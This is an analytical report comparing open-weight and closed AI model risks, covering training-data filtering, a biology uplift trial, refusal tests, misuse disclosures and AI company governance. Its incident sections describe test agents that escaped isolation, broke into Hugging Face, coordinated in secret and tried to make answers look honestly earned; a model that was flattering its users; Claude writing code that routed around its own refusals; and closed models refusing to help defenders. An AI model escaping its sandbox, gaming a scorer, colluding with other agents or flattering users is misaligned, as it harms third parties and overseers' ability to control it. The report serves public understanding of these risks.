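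Filtering only controls what a model learns in training. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds in a document while answering a question. O'Brien and colleagues note that somebody who already has the right document may not need much help from a model. But experts are better than novices at searching for technical answers, so a more knowledgeable model might also be better at finding the right document. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that, as far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

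Filtering the training text suits biology because the dangerous knowledge is specialised. A model is unlikely to work out a laboratory technique from novels and recipes, so removing a small share of its training text can leave a gap in what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues found no such benefit for general tendencies such as rudeness or agreeing to harmful requests. They suspect that a model can pick these up from almost any text, while precise facts come from a small number of documents.

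Hacking is closer to ordinary programming. An engineer needs to understand a flaw to repair it, and much the same knowledge helps someone exploit it. Removing everything useful to an attacker from the training text would also remove much that defenders and ordinary programmers need. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can work when harmful and useful abilities are so closely linked. GLM-5.3 also improved at hacking by practicing on tasks that a program could check, and filtering its training text would not have removed what it learned that way.

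The filtered models were also much smaller than Kimi K3, with 6.9 billion weights compared with 2.8 trillion, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train them to compete with other models of their size. A much larger model may infer missing facts from related ones, in which case a filter would have to remove much more. Filtering also makes a model less useful to honest biologists. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company with a closed model could give trusted researchers access to a separate database of the missing material. The developer of an open model cannot limit the model to people it trusts.

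### Novices in a laboratory

A model that answers questions about viruses correctly may still be little help to someone with no laboratory experience. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

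The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless and carried a fluorescent protein. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

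The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gives no reason to think AI raised the completion rate.

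The trial doesn't give much reason to rule this out either, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing.

The participants with AI did better on some intermediate measures. In the cell-growing task, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

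After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% *credible interval* was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true multiplier has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the data and the model's assumptions. If 20% of novices would succeed at a task using only the internet, the central estimate implies that 28% would succeed with AI, but the interval runs from 15%, which would mean AI hindered them, to 52%. The model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

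A multiplier of 1.42 would still matter if very many people had access, because the expected number of disasters rises in proportion to each person's chance of causing one. However, causing a disaster would take much more than success at one practice task. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and the researchers had already bought the materials and simplified the DNA task. The participants also didn't have to use the product of one task in the next.

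The experiment resembles a test of open models because, although the participants used closed models, the companies' filters for dangerous requests were switched off, as they would be for somebody running an open model on their own. The comparison with the internet shows what such a model adds to ordinary search tools, but not what an open model adds beyond a closed one with its filters on.

By June 2026, people could download a model with general ability at least comparable to that of the models in the trial. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out four months after the trial ended. The models in the trial often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, but Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that make fewer such errors. People are also becoming more practised at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group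 never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a cell culture can show a problem that a beginner would not know how to describe.

Some obstacles may remain however good the models become. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make this work easy for beginners. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate, and it provides little evidence about people with some training, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. A new trial would need 2026 models and either more participants or easier tasks, so that enough people finish to compare the groups. A third group using open models would show whether the trial's conclusions apply to those models.

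### What refusals are worth in an open model

In 2026 the safety nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and *dual-use* biology, which can serve both research and weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused consistently.

The US government's results, from CAISI, are slightly more favourable to GLM-5.2, although CAISI also found that the model's safeguards let it help build exploits. GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American comparison models, which suggests that it blocked some. It also seemed harder to manipulate through prompts than other Chinese open models. CAISI may have asked more obviously dangerous questions than SaferAI, which could explain the difference because refusal rates depend heavily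 on what testers ask.

Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more and still published its weights, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused. After OpenAI retrained it, it scored higher than the rough estimate for human experts. A published model's refusals therefore show what a casual user will encounter, but are a poor guide to what a determined attacker can get from it.

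SaferAI's result is most relevant to people who would ask a model for something harmful but would not retrain one to get it, and Z.ai did nothing to stop them. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals probably made little difference to well-funded attackers, who could have removed any refusals anyway. The safeguards of closed models also fail, sometimes against people with modest skills.

A model that complies with a request to attack a network may still be unable to do it. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, and its paper *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did best on short, well-defined tasks. The model solved three tasks that required several steps and a change of approach when the first attempt failed, but completed none of the longer scenarios in which an attacker has to move through several stages.

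A refusal test alone cannot determine which model is more dangerous, because the danger also depends on how many of the requested attacks each model is able to carry out. In a hypothetical example, a closed model can carry out 40% of the attacks people ask for but refuses 95% of the requests, while an open model refuses nothing but succeeds only 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 requests, the closed model completes 20 attacks and the open model 100. If the closed model refused only half the requests, it would complete 200.

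### Protections that could survive release

Casper and colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open models. They doubt that any safeguard can be permanent, because enough retraining on enough data can remove it from any model. The practical goal is to make removal expensive or difficult. The main options differ in how much protection they still give after someone has downloaded the model.

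| Protection | What remains after download | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request filters and monitoring | Nothing, unless the user chooses to run them | The developer cannot enforce them |
| Trained refusals | An obstacle for casual users | Retraining removes them |
| *Unlearning*: training a finished model to lose dangerous knowledge | Some resistance | Often fails within a few hundred steps |
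| Filtering the training data | The most resistance so far, for specialised knowledge | Unproven for hacking and for very large models |
| Watermarks in the weights | A way to identify some copies | Does not prevent misuse; ordinary changes can erase some of them |

Researchers who design an unlearning method often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of retraining examples. When other researchers test such methods, the best withstand only several hundred steps of retraining. The more durable methods tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues suggest applying these methods for longer, or from the beginning of training, but think it possible that no method applied after the main training can remove knowledge completely.

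Another idea is to teach a model false information about dangerous procedures, so that an attacker who removed its refusals would get useless answers. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by adding false biology documents to the last stage of training. It worked no better than filtering alone, and the documents often made the filtered models score higher on the test, perhaps because familiarity with the subject helped them guess. Combining filtering with one kind of unlearning worked better, protecting the models against a wider range of attacks, though not all of them.

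Developers could also use a *split deployment*, in which users run part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its own server and can still cut off access. This makes the model slower, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part if it is small. Publishing a model in encrypted form is much further off, since existing methods can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, while the larger Apertus model has 70 billion. Neither would be an open-weight release in the usual sense, because nobody could run the model without the developer. Casper and colleagues see both methods as possible steps towards a full release.

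Few developers report using any of these protections. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open language models of 2025, each from a different organisation. Six mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, sometimes in only a sentence or two. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when somebody retrains the model for harm. The others may have done such work without reporting it, but Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to develop strong protections for open models.

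Releasing a model in stages can uncover a problem while the developer is still able to act, though it does nothing to protect the model once the weights are out. None of the ten reports mentioned a staged release. Z.ai allowed about two weeks for GLM-5.3, which may be enough to find an obvious fault but is too short for a laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues', which took eight weeks before analysis.

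## Records of real misuse and accidents

Unlike in a test, nobody knows how many times people have tried to misuse a model or how many of those attempts failed, because people who misuse models try to hide it. Most of the detailed public cases come from companies that monitor their own services, and Anthropic has published the most detailed ones.

### What Anthropic found on its own service

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that somebody was using Claude to break into other organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025), published that November, blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group went after about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people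 chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, told the authorities and contacted some of the targets, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded by then.

Outsiders could check very little of this. Investigators who publish an account of a break-in usually include *indicators of compromise*, traces such as network addresses that help other defenders look for the same attack. Anthropic gave none, and CyberScoop reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained about the omission. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, makes the same criticism. MITRE's *Anthropic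 AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, uses Anthropic's name for the group and gives the same number of targets, so it may not be independent confirmation.

Anthropic's next large disclosure, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It was easier to check because it includes traces for many of the hacking cases, and Microsoft had already described one espionage group's method of theft in July. The report also covers misuse other than hacking. A studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on dating apps, and they talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026.

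A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all of them. The group test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and within hours it was asking Claude why. Anthropic then banned the accounts, but the group could keep using a simulation toolkit it had already built, which works without Claude.

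### The biology cases

The same disclosure describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. All were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

One case began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous, and although the applicants appeared to be civilians, the work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days and changed the platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code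 for this change, because the operator had described the problem as excessive refusals.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting bird flu to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher had to use two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks they gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis.

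The filters had less effect in the other three cases. Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim of the research was to weaken a virus, although the findings could also help someone strengthen one. The filters also did little to stop two researchers working on toxins. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known biological weapons, but these researchers were experts working on new compounds that might become medicines.

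The bird flu case is the best real-world evidence here that a closed model's safeguards can limit what somebody gets from it. The safeguards only work while that person has no better model to turn to. GLM-5.2, for example, is newer and generally more capable than Sonnet 4, and its biology safeguards are looser than those of American models. By May 2026, the platform for life scientists was already sending some refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic doesn't say whether that model was open or closed. If it was closed, the weak point was another company's safeguards, and a rule against open weights would not have helped.

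Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions, countries and some of the biological agents because identifying the scientists could endanger them. This is a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot judge how worrying the projects were. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

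*AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are. Anthropic has an interest in being seen as careful. But it also disclosed that a banned operator had returned within days and that Claude had helped build a way around its own refusals, neither of which makes it look careful.

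### What people have done with open-weight models

Open models leave no central record of this kind, so evidence of misuse has to come from victims, police, or researchers who find the results. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse images, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted on one dark-web forum in a single month. Its analysts examined 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal. People can make such images offline with open models like Stable Diffusion, and no company sees the request.

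In July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported that attackers had targeted Ukrainian officials with malware that used Qwen 2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to generate the commands it ran on infected computers. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The team found the malware through the emails that carried it, without help from the model's developer.

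Anthropic also saw evidence of local models being used. A researcher in China who used Claude to build software for suppressing air defences had connected the software to another model running on an internal network. Anthropic could see the connection only because the researcher was also using Claude.

CBS News reports that a search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face finds more than 8,000 models. The word describes models altered to stop refusing requests. Such models are easy to find, but the count doesn't measure how many people have used them to do harm. People also download them for research, for fiction, or because they dislike being refused.

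These are scattered cases that different people found for different reasons, and they don't add up to a rate of misuse.

### Why the counts cannot be compared

The number of reported cases can't show whether people misuse open or closed models more unless we know how likely each kind of misuse is to be discovered. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a closed model and its developer catches 10% of them, while 5,000 misuse an open model at home and victims or the police trace 0.5% of those cases to the model. The public record will then contain 100 cases for the closed model and 25 for the open one, although five times as many people misused the open one. These figures are invented, and others could make the open model look worse than it is.

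A short list of cases involving open models therefore doesn't show that those models are safe. Anthropic's list isn't a representative sample either, since the company says it chose notable and novel cases rather than typical ones.

Where a model runs can matter more than whether its weights are public. The malware in Ukraine sent its requests to an online service run by Hugging Face, which could have logged or blocked them. Anthropic can miss misuse even on its own service. Some customers use Claude under arrangements in which nobody keeps the content of their requests, as the platform for life scientists did. One hacker ran a month-long campaign with stolen access keys, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners.

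Victims often cannot tell which model was used to attack them. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that AI agents had broken into the company's systems. The company did not know at the time whether the agents were running on a closed model or an open one. If the investigation had ended there, nobody could have counted the attack against either closed or open models.

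### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, and had made them less likely to refuse so that it could find out how much they could do. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and onto the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on sale, played a smaller part.

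According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models and datasets.

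OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent leaving messages for other agents in a file-sharing system, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity crashed the file-sharing system. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July.

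Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in about a week after it happened. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its own systems led OpenAI to the agents, and on 20 July it connected them to the attack.

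*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August, explains the causes. During training, models had sometimes earned rewards by cheating, which may have made them more likely to cheat in the test. They also rarely gave up, even on problems that seemed impossible. Of the 898 problems in ExploitGym, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the problems that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were supposed to work separately shared discoveries and sometimes took on one another's goals.

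At OpenAI's request, the AI safety research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts. They counted some 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, about 700 of which took part in the attack. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their answers look honestly earned. OpenAI had said in July that the agents broke in to get the answers, but the agents had already found a way to produce them before the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check whether answers looked honestly earned, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

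Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, and the break-ins affected three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April. The public therefore learned of some of these events months later, and only after another company's accident had made the news, and there may be others that nobody has looked for.

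### Whether commercial control was to blame

The published accounts don't show that OpenAI kept the test running to make or save money. A government laboratory could have had the same accident if it had trained a model with the same flawed rewards, reduced its refusals and isolated it as badly. OpenAI said in July that the stricter controls it was introducing came "at the cost of research velocity". A company in a race has a reason to avoid slowing its research, so competition may have contributed to the weak controls, but this is a guess about motives. The pauses that followed are better evidence on the profit claim, because the companies lost time by pausing.

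Hugging Face detected the break-in with its own monitoring and announced it before it knew who was responsible, so the accident would have come to light even if no company had controlled the model. OpenAI's control did help afterwards, because OpenAI had records that tied its agents to the attack, could give transcripts to METR and Redwood, and could lock the research model away. If the agents had been running on a stranger's computer, investigators might have had none of this. But OpenAI also decided how much outsiders could see. It limited the outside review to the events of 7 to 13 July, and Forlini notes that it did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

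Keeping the weights secret did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents belonged to OpenAI, the model's developer. But if the model had been available for download, many more organisations could have run similar tests, some with worse isolation than OpenAI's. OpenAI expects open models to have comparable abilities soon. Repeating the accident on the same scale would still take a lot of hardware, because it involved hundreds of agents, and the ones mainly responsible used exceptionally large amounts of computing to reason about their tasks.

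### Why the defenders used an open model

Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable refused to help with much of Hugging Face's investigation, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The records Hugging Face needed to analyse were full of real attack commands, which triggered the models' safeguards.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Investigators used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the order of the attack and work out which passwords and keys the agents had touched. They finished in hours, and say that such work usually takes days. The time saved can matter a great deal, because an intruder can keep using a stolen key until somebody replaces it. The analysis also didn't send the stolen passwords in the records outside the company's systems.

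This is good evidence that open models can help defenders in practice, but it is only one case, from a company whose business depends on open models. GLM-5.2 sped up the investigation, but Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion. Hugging Face says the experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. It advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and to test it before they need it.

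Closed companies could solve much of this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face, but only after the attack. An organisation that has never applied for such access may lose the most important hours waiting for approval. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at Cambridge quoted in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, says that some companies offer special access for research on defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. Defenders also need research on attacks, because they have to know what an attacker could do.

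The table sets the incidents side by side and shows which claim each one bears on.

| Incident | Kind of model | Who detected it | Could anyone stop it? | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Closed (Claude) | Anthropic | Yes, by banning accounts, but after a handful of break-ins | Openness: supports it, since the developer could cut off access |
| Missile software in Yemen, disclosed 2026 | Closed (Claude) | Anthropic | Partly; the group kept its offline toolkit | Openness: weak support |
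| Biology cases, 2026 | Closed (Claude) | Anthropic | Partly; one operator returned within days | Openness: mixed, since filters limited one user but others found ways round them |
| Abuse images, 2023 | Open image models | Internet Watch Foundation | Authorities can act against forums and users, but nobody can recall the models | Openness: supports it |
| Malware in Ukraine, 2025 | Open-weight (Qwen), on a hosted service | CERT-UA | The host could block requests, but not private copies | Openness: supports it, though hosting gave some control |
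| Break-in at Hugging Face, 2026 | Closed, mainly an unreleased research model | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes, but OpenAI locked the model away only after the break-in | Profit: unclear. Openness: mixed, since secret weights did not prevent the attack and an open model helped the defenders |
| Break-ins during Anthropic's and Meta's tests, disclosed 2026 | Closed, in tests before release | Unclear; the companies disclosed them | The developers could stop the tests, but the break-ins had already happened | Profit: unclear |

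## What companies did when money and safety conflicted

OpenAI is the longest-running example of a developer that set out to make AI safe and later depended on investors. It began as a nonprofit, so its history also shows how the founders behaved before they had investors to please. Much of the evidence comes from emails that became public because of Musk's lawsuit against the company. OpenAI published many of them itself and had an incentive to choose the ones that helped its case.

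### How a charity came to need investors

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of the founders' correspondence, and shows that they were worried about a rival before they had an organisation or shareholders.

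*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces a November 2015 email in which Altman proposed a safeguard for the nonprofit's bylaws. The board would have to consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' employment contracts would refer to this rule. Musk replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better.

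OpenAI's nonprofit never had much money by its rivals' standards. Its founders announced a $1 billion funding commitment, but OpenAI says it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Greg Brockman, another founder, that AGI would probably take less than $10 billion of hardware. The donations, about $135 million in total, would have covered just over 1% of $10 billion.

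Sutskever explained in his emails why costs were rising so fast. Until then, extra chips had let researchers run more experiments at once but had not made a single large experiment much faster, so a university laboratory could still compete with Google. New methods let hundreds of chips work together on one experiment. He estimated that this made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000.

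He also wanted OpenAI to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. OpenAI was still a charity when he wrote this, so pressure from investors cannot explain why he wanted to get far ahead of everyone else. In this case, at least, rivalry led to the dependence on profit, because the founders wanted to win and turned to investors when donors were not giving enough.

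Later that month Brockman proposed three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company making AI and hardware from 2018, and eventually a government project, whose date he gave as "??". Musk agreed on forming a for-profit company, and in September he registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. According to OpenAI, he also demanded a majority of the shares, full control and the job of chief executive, and the others refused to give one person that much power over AGI. He left in February 2018. That December he told the others they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

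In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI made public part of what Sutskever had told Musk privately in 2016. It said that safety and security concerns would probably lead it to publish less. It also promised that if another careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control, which allowed it to raise more money than it ever had from donations. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit (*OpenAI LP*, 2019). Only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

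### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's board used that power once, on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

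Many employees had money at stake. Bloomberg had reported the month before that OpenAI was negotiating a sale of staff shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and those talks would have ended if the company had collapsed. But loyalty to Altman, anger at a board that explained very little, and fear for their jobs could also have led employees to sign the letter.

Altman's dismissal may not have been about safety. In March 2024, OpenAI reported that WilmerHale, the law firm it had commissioned to review the dismissal, blamed a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, gave a different account that May on *The TED AI Show*. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about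 the company's safety processes. A board needs reliable information about safety to do its job, even when no danger is imminent.

Whatever the cause, the episode showed a weakness in the 2019 structure. The board could legally dismiss the chief executive, but it had no way to keep the researchers. If nearly all of them had moved to Microsoft, the nonprofit would have controlled an office and some model weights, while the team would have worked for a company that answers to ordinary shareholders.

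### What the attorneys general asked for

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the capped-profit company into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The nonprofit would have received shares and spent the proceeds on charity, but it would have lost control of the business. OpenAI argued that investors putting in such large sums wanted ordinary shares. One investor, the Japanese company SoftBank, announced in April 2025 that it could cut its investment from up to $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year.

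In May 2025, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have taken control away from the nonprofit, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Attorneys general supervise charities on the public's behalf and can sue to protect the charities' assets. The restructuring went ahead that October. It abolished the caps on investors' returns and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a stake worth $130 billion at the time, according to SFist.

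Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, published the main conditions on which she would not object, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, reached a similar agreement:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission. They have to ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee belongs to the foundation instead of the company. It can demand further safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own risk limits would allow it.
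- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, although he can attend its meetings.
- OpenAI has to tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These terms are stricter than the law requires of an ordinary public benefit corporation, whose directors weigh shareholders' interests against the stated purpose on every question. But their effect still depends on who sits on the boards. Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026) reports that the foundation's board and the company's were identical except for one person, and calls one overruling the other a theoretical possibility.

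The foundation also has a financial interest in OpenAI's value, because nearly all of its wealth is in the company's shares. A decision that lowered that value by 10% would have cost the foundation $13 billion at the 2025 price, money it could otherwise have spent on medical research or AI safety. Its directors could sincerely believe that a risky release would do more good than harm, because the gains would go to charity.

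### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit, filed in 2024, could have produced a court ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises. He argued that his donations had created a *charitable trust*, which requires whoever holds the money to use it for a particular charitable purpose. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that he claimed to have donated on the conditions that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial.

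He also accused Altman and Brockman of *unjust enrichment* (keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else) and Microsoft of helping OpenAI break the trust. According to The Free Press Journal, he wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the 2025 restructuring. Piedmont Exedra reported that he sought $134 billion, while Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) put the figure at $150 billion, to go to a charitable trust.

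The trial in Oakland began on 27 April 2026, and more than 20 witnesses testified over 11 days. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue over the charitable trust and two over unjust enrichment. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the resulting cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021. The jury found that any harm to him had happened before those dates. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023.

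The jury's verdict was advisory, so the judge made the decision. She accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the verdict.

This ruling decided only whether the claims were filed in time. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language legal analysis that cites court documents, explains that jurors had to skip the remaining questions on the verdict form once they found a claim late. They never considered whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether anyone had enriched himself unjustly, so neither Musk nor OpenAI can fairly cite the outcome as a judgment on those points. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) makes the same observation.

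Musk promised to appeal, but parts of the lawsuit are still going on. The day after the verdict, he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed, which would let him appeal without waiting for the rest. Mondaq, which follows the case as far as a filing of 10 August, reports that she had not entered one and that he had not filed a notice of appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still described the appeal only as something Musk had said he would do. His company xAI went to the federal appeals court in the summer, but in a different case, about trade secrets. Any appeal over the nonprofit may struggle because, according to DW, the judge considered the timing a question of fact, and appeal courts seldom overturn such findings.

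The unresolved parts of the case are mostly about competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by discouraging OpenAI's investors from backing competitors and by granting each other exclusive rights to technology and computing power. In June the judge expressed doubt about these claims, citing the "fierce competition" in AI. In July she appointed a retired judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate the whole dispute, including OpenAI's counterclaims (NDTV Profit, *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator*). A separate competition case that Musk's companies brought in Texas is due for trial on 15 March 2027.

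The testimony is more useful than the verdict for judging the profit claim. Brockman told the court that the mission was his first priority, but his private journal had notes on how he might make a billion dollars. Piedmont Exedra puts his gains since then at about $30 billion. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, said that people in nonprofits usually accept lower pay because they care about the mission. OpenAI's founders had come to believe that they could not hire the best researchers on those terms.

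This shows that the founders' motives included personal wealth as well as the need for chips, but it does not show that they would have made any safety decision differently if they had been poor. Musk's own conduct also weakens his credibility as an advocate for the nonprofit model. In 2025 he led an investor group that offered $97 billion for the nonprofit's assets, and he now develops AI inside SpaceX, a for-profit company that he controls.

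### A model that flattered its users

A much smaller decision in April 2025 shows more directly how a commercial measure of success can affect a model. On 25 April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon noticed that it praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and delusions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had started using ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new reward favoured flattery. It also weakened the influence of an older reward that had kept flattery in check.

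OpenAI also had a warning before the release, when some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the automatic test results looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It gave the test results and user feedback more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

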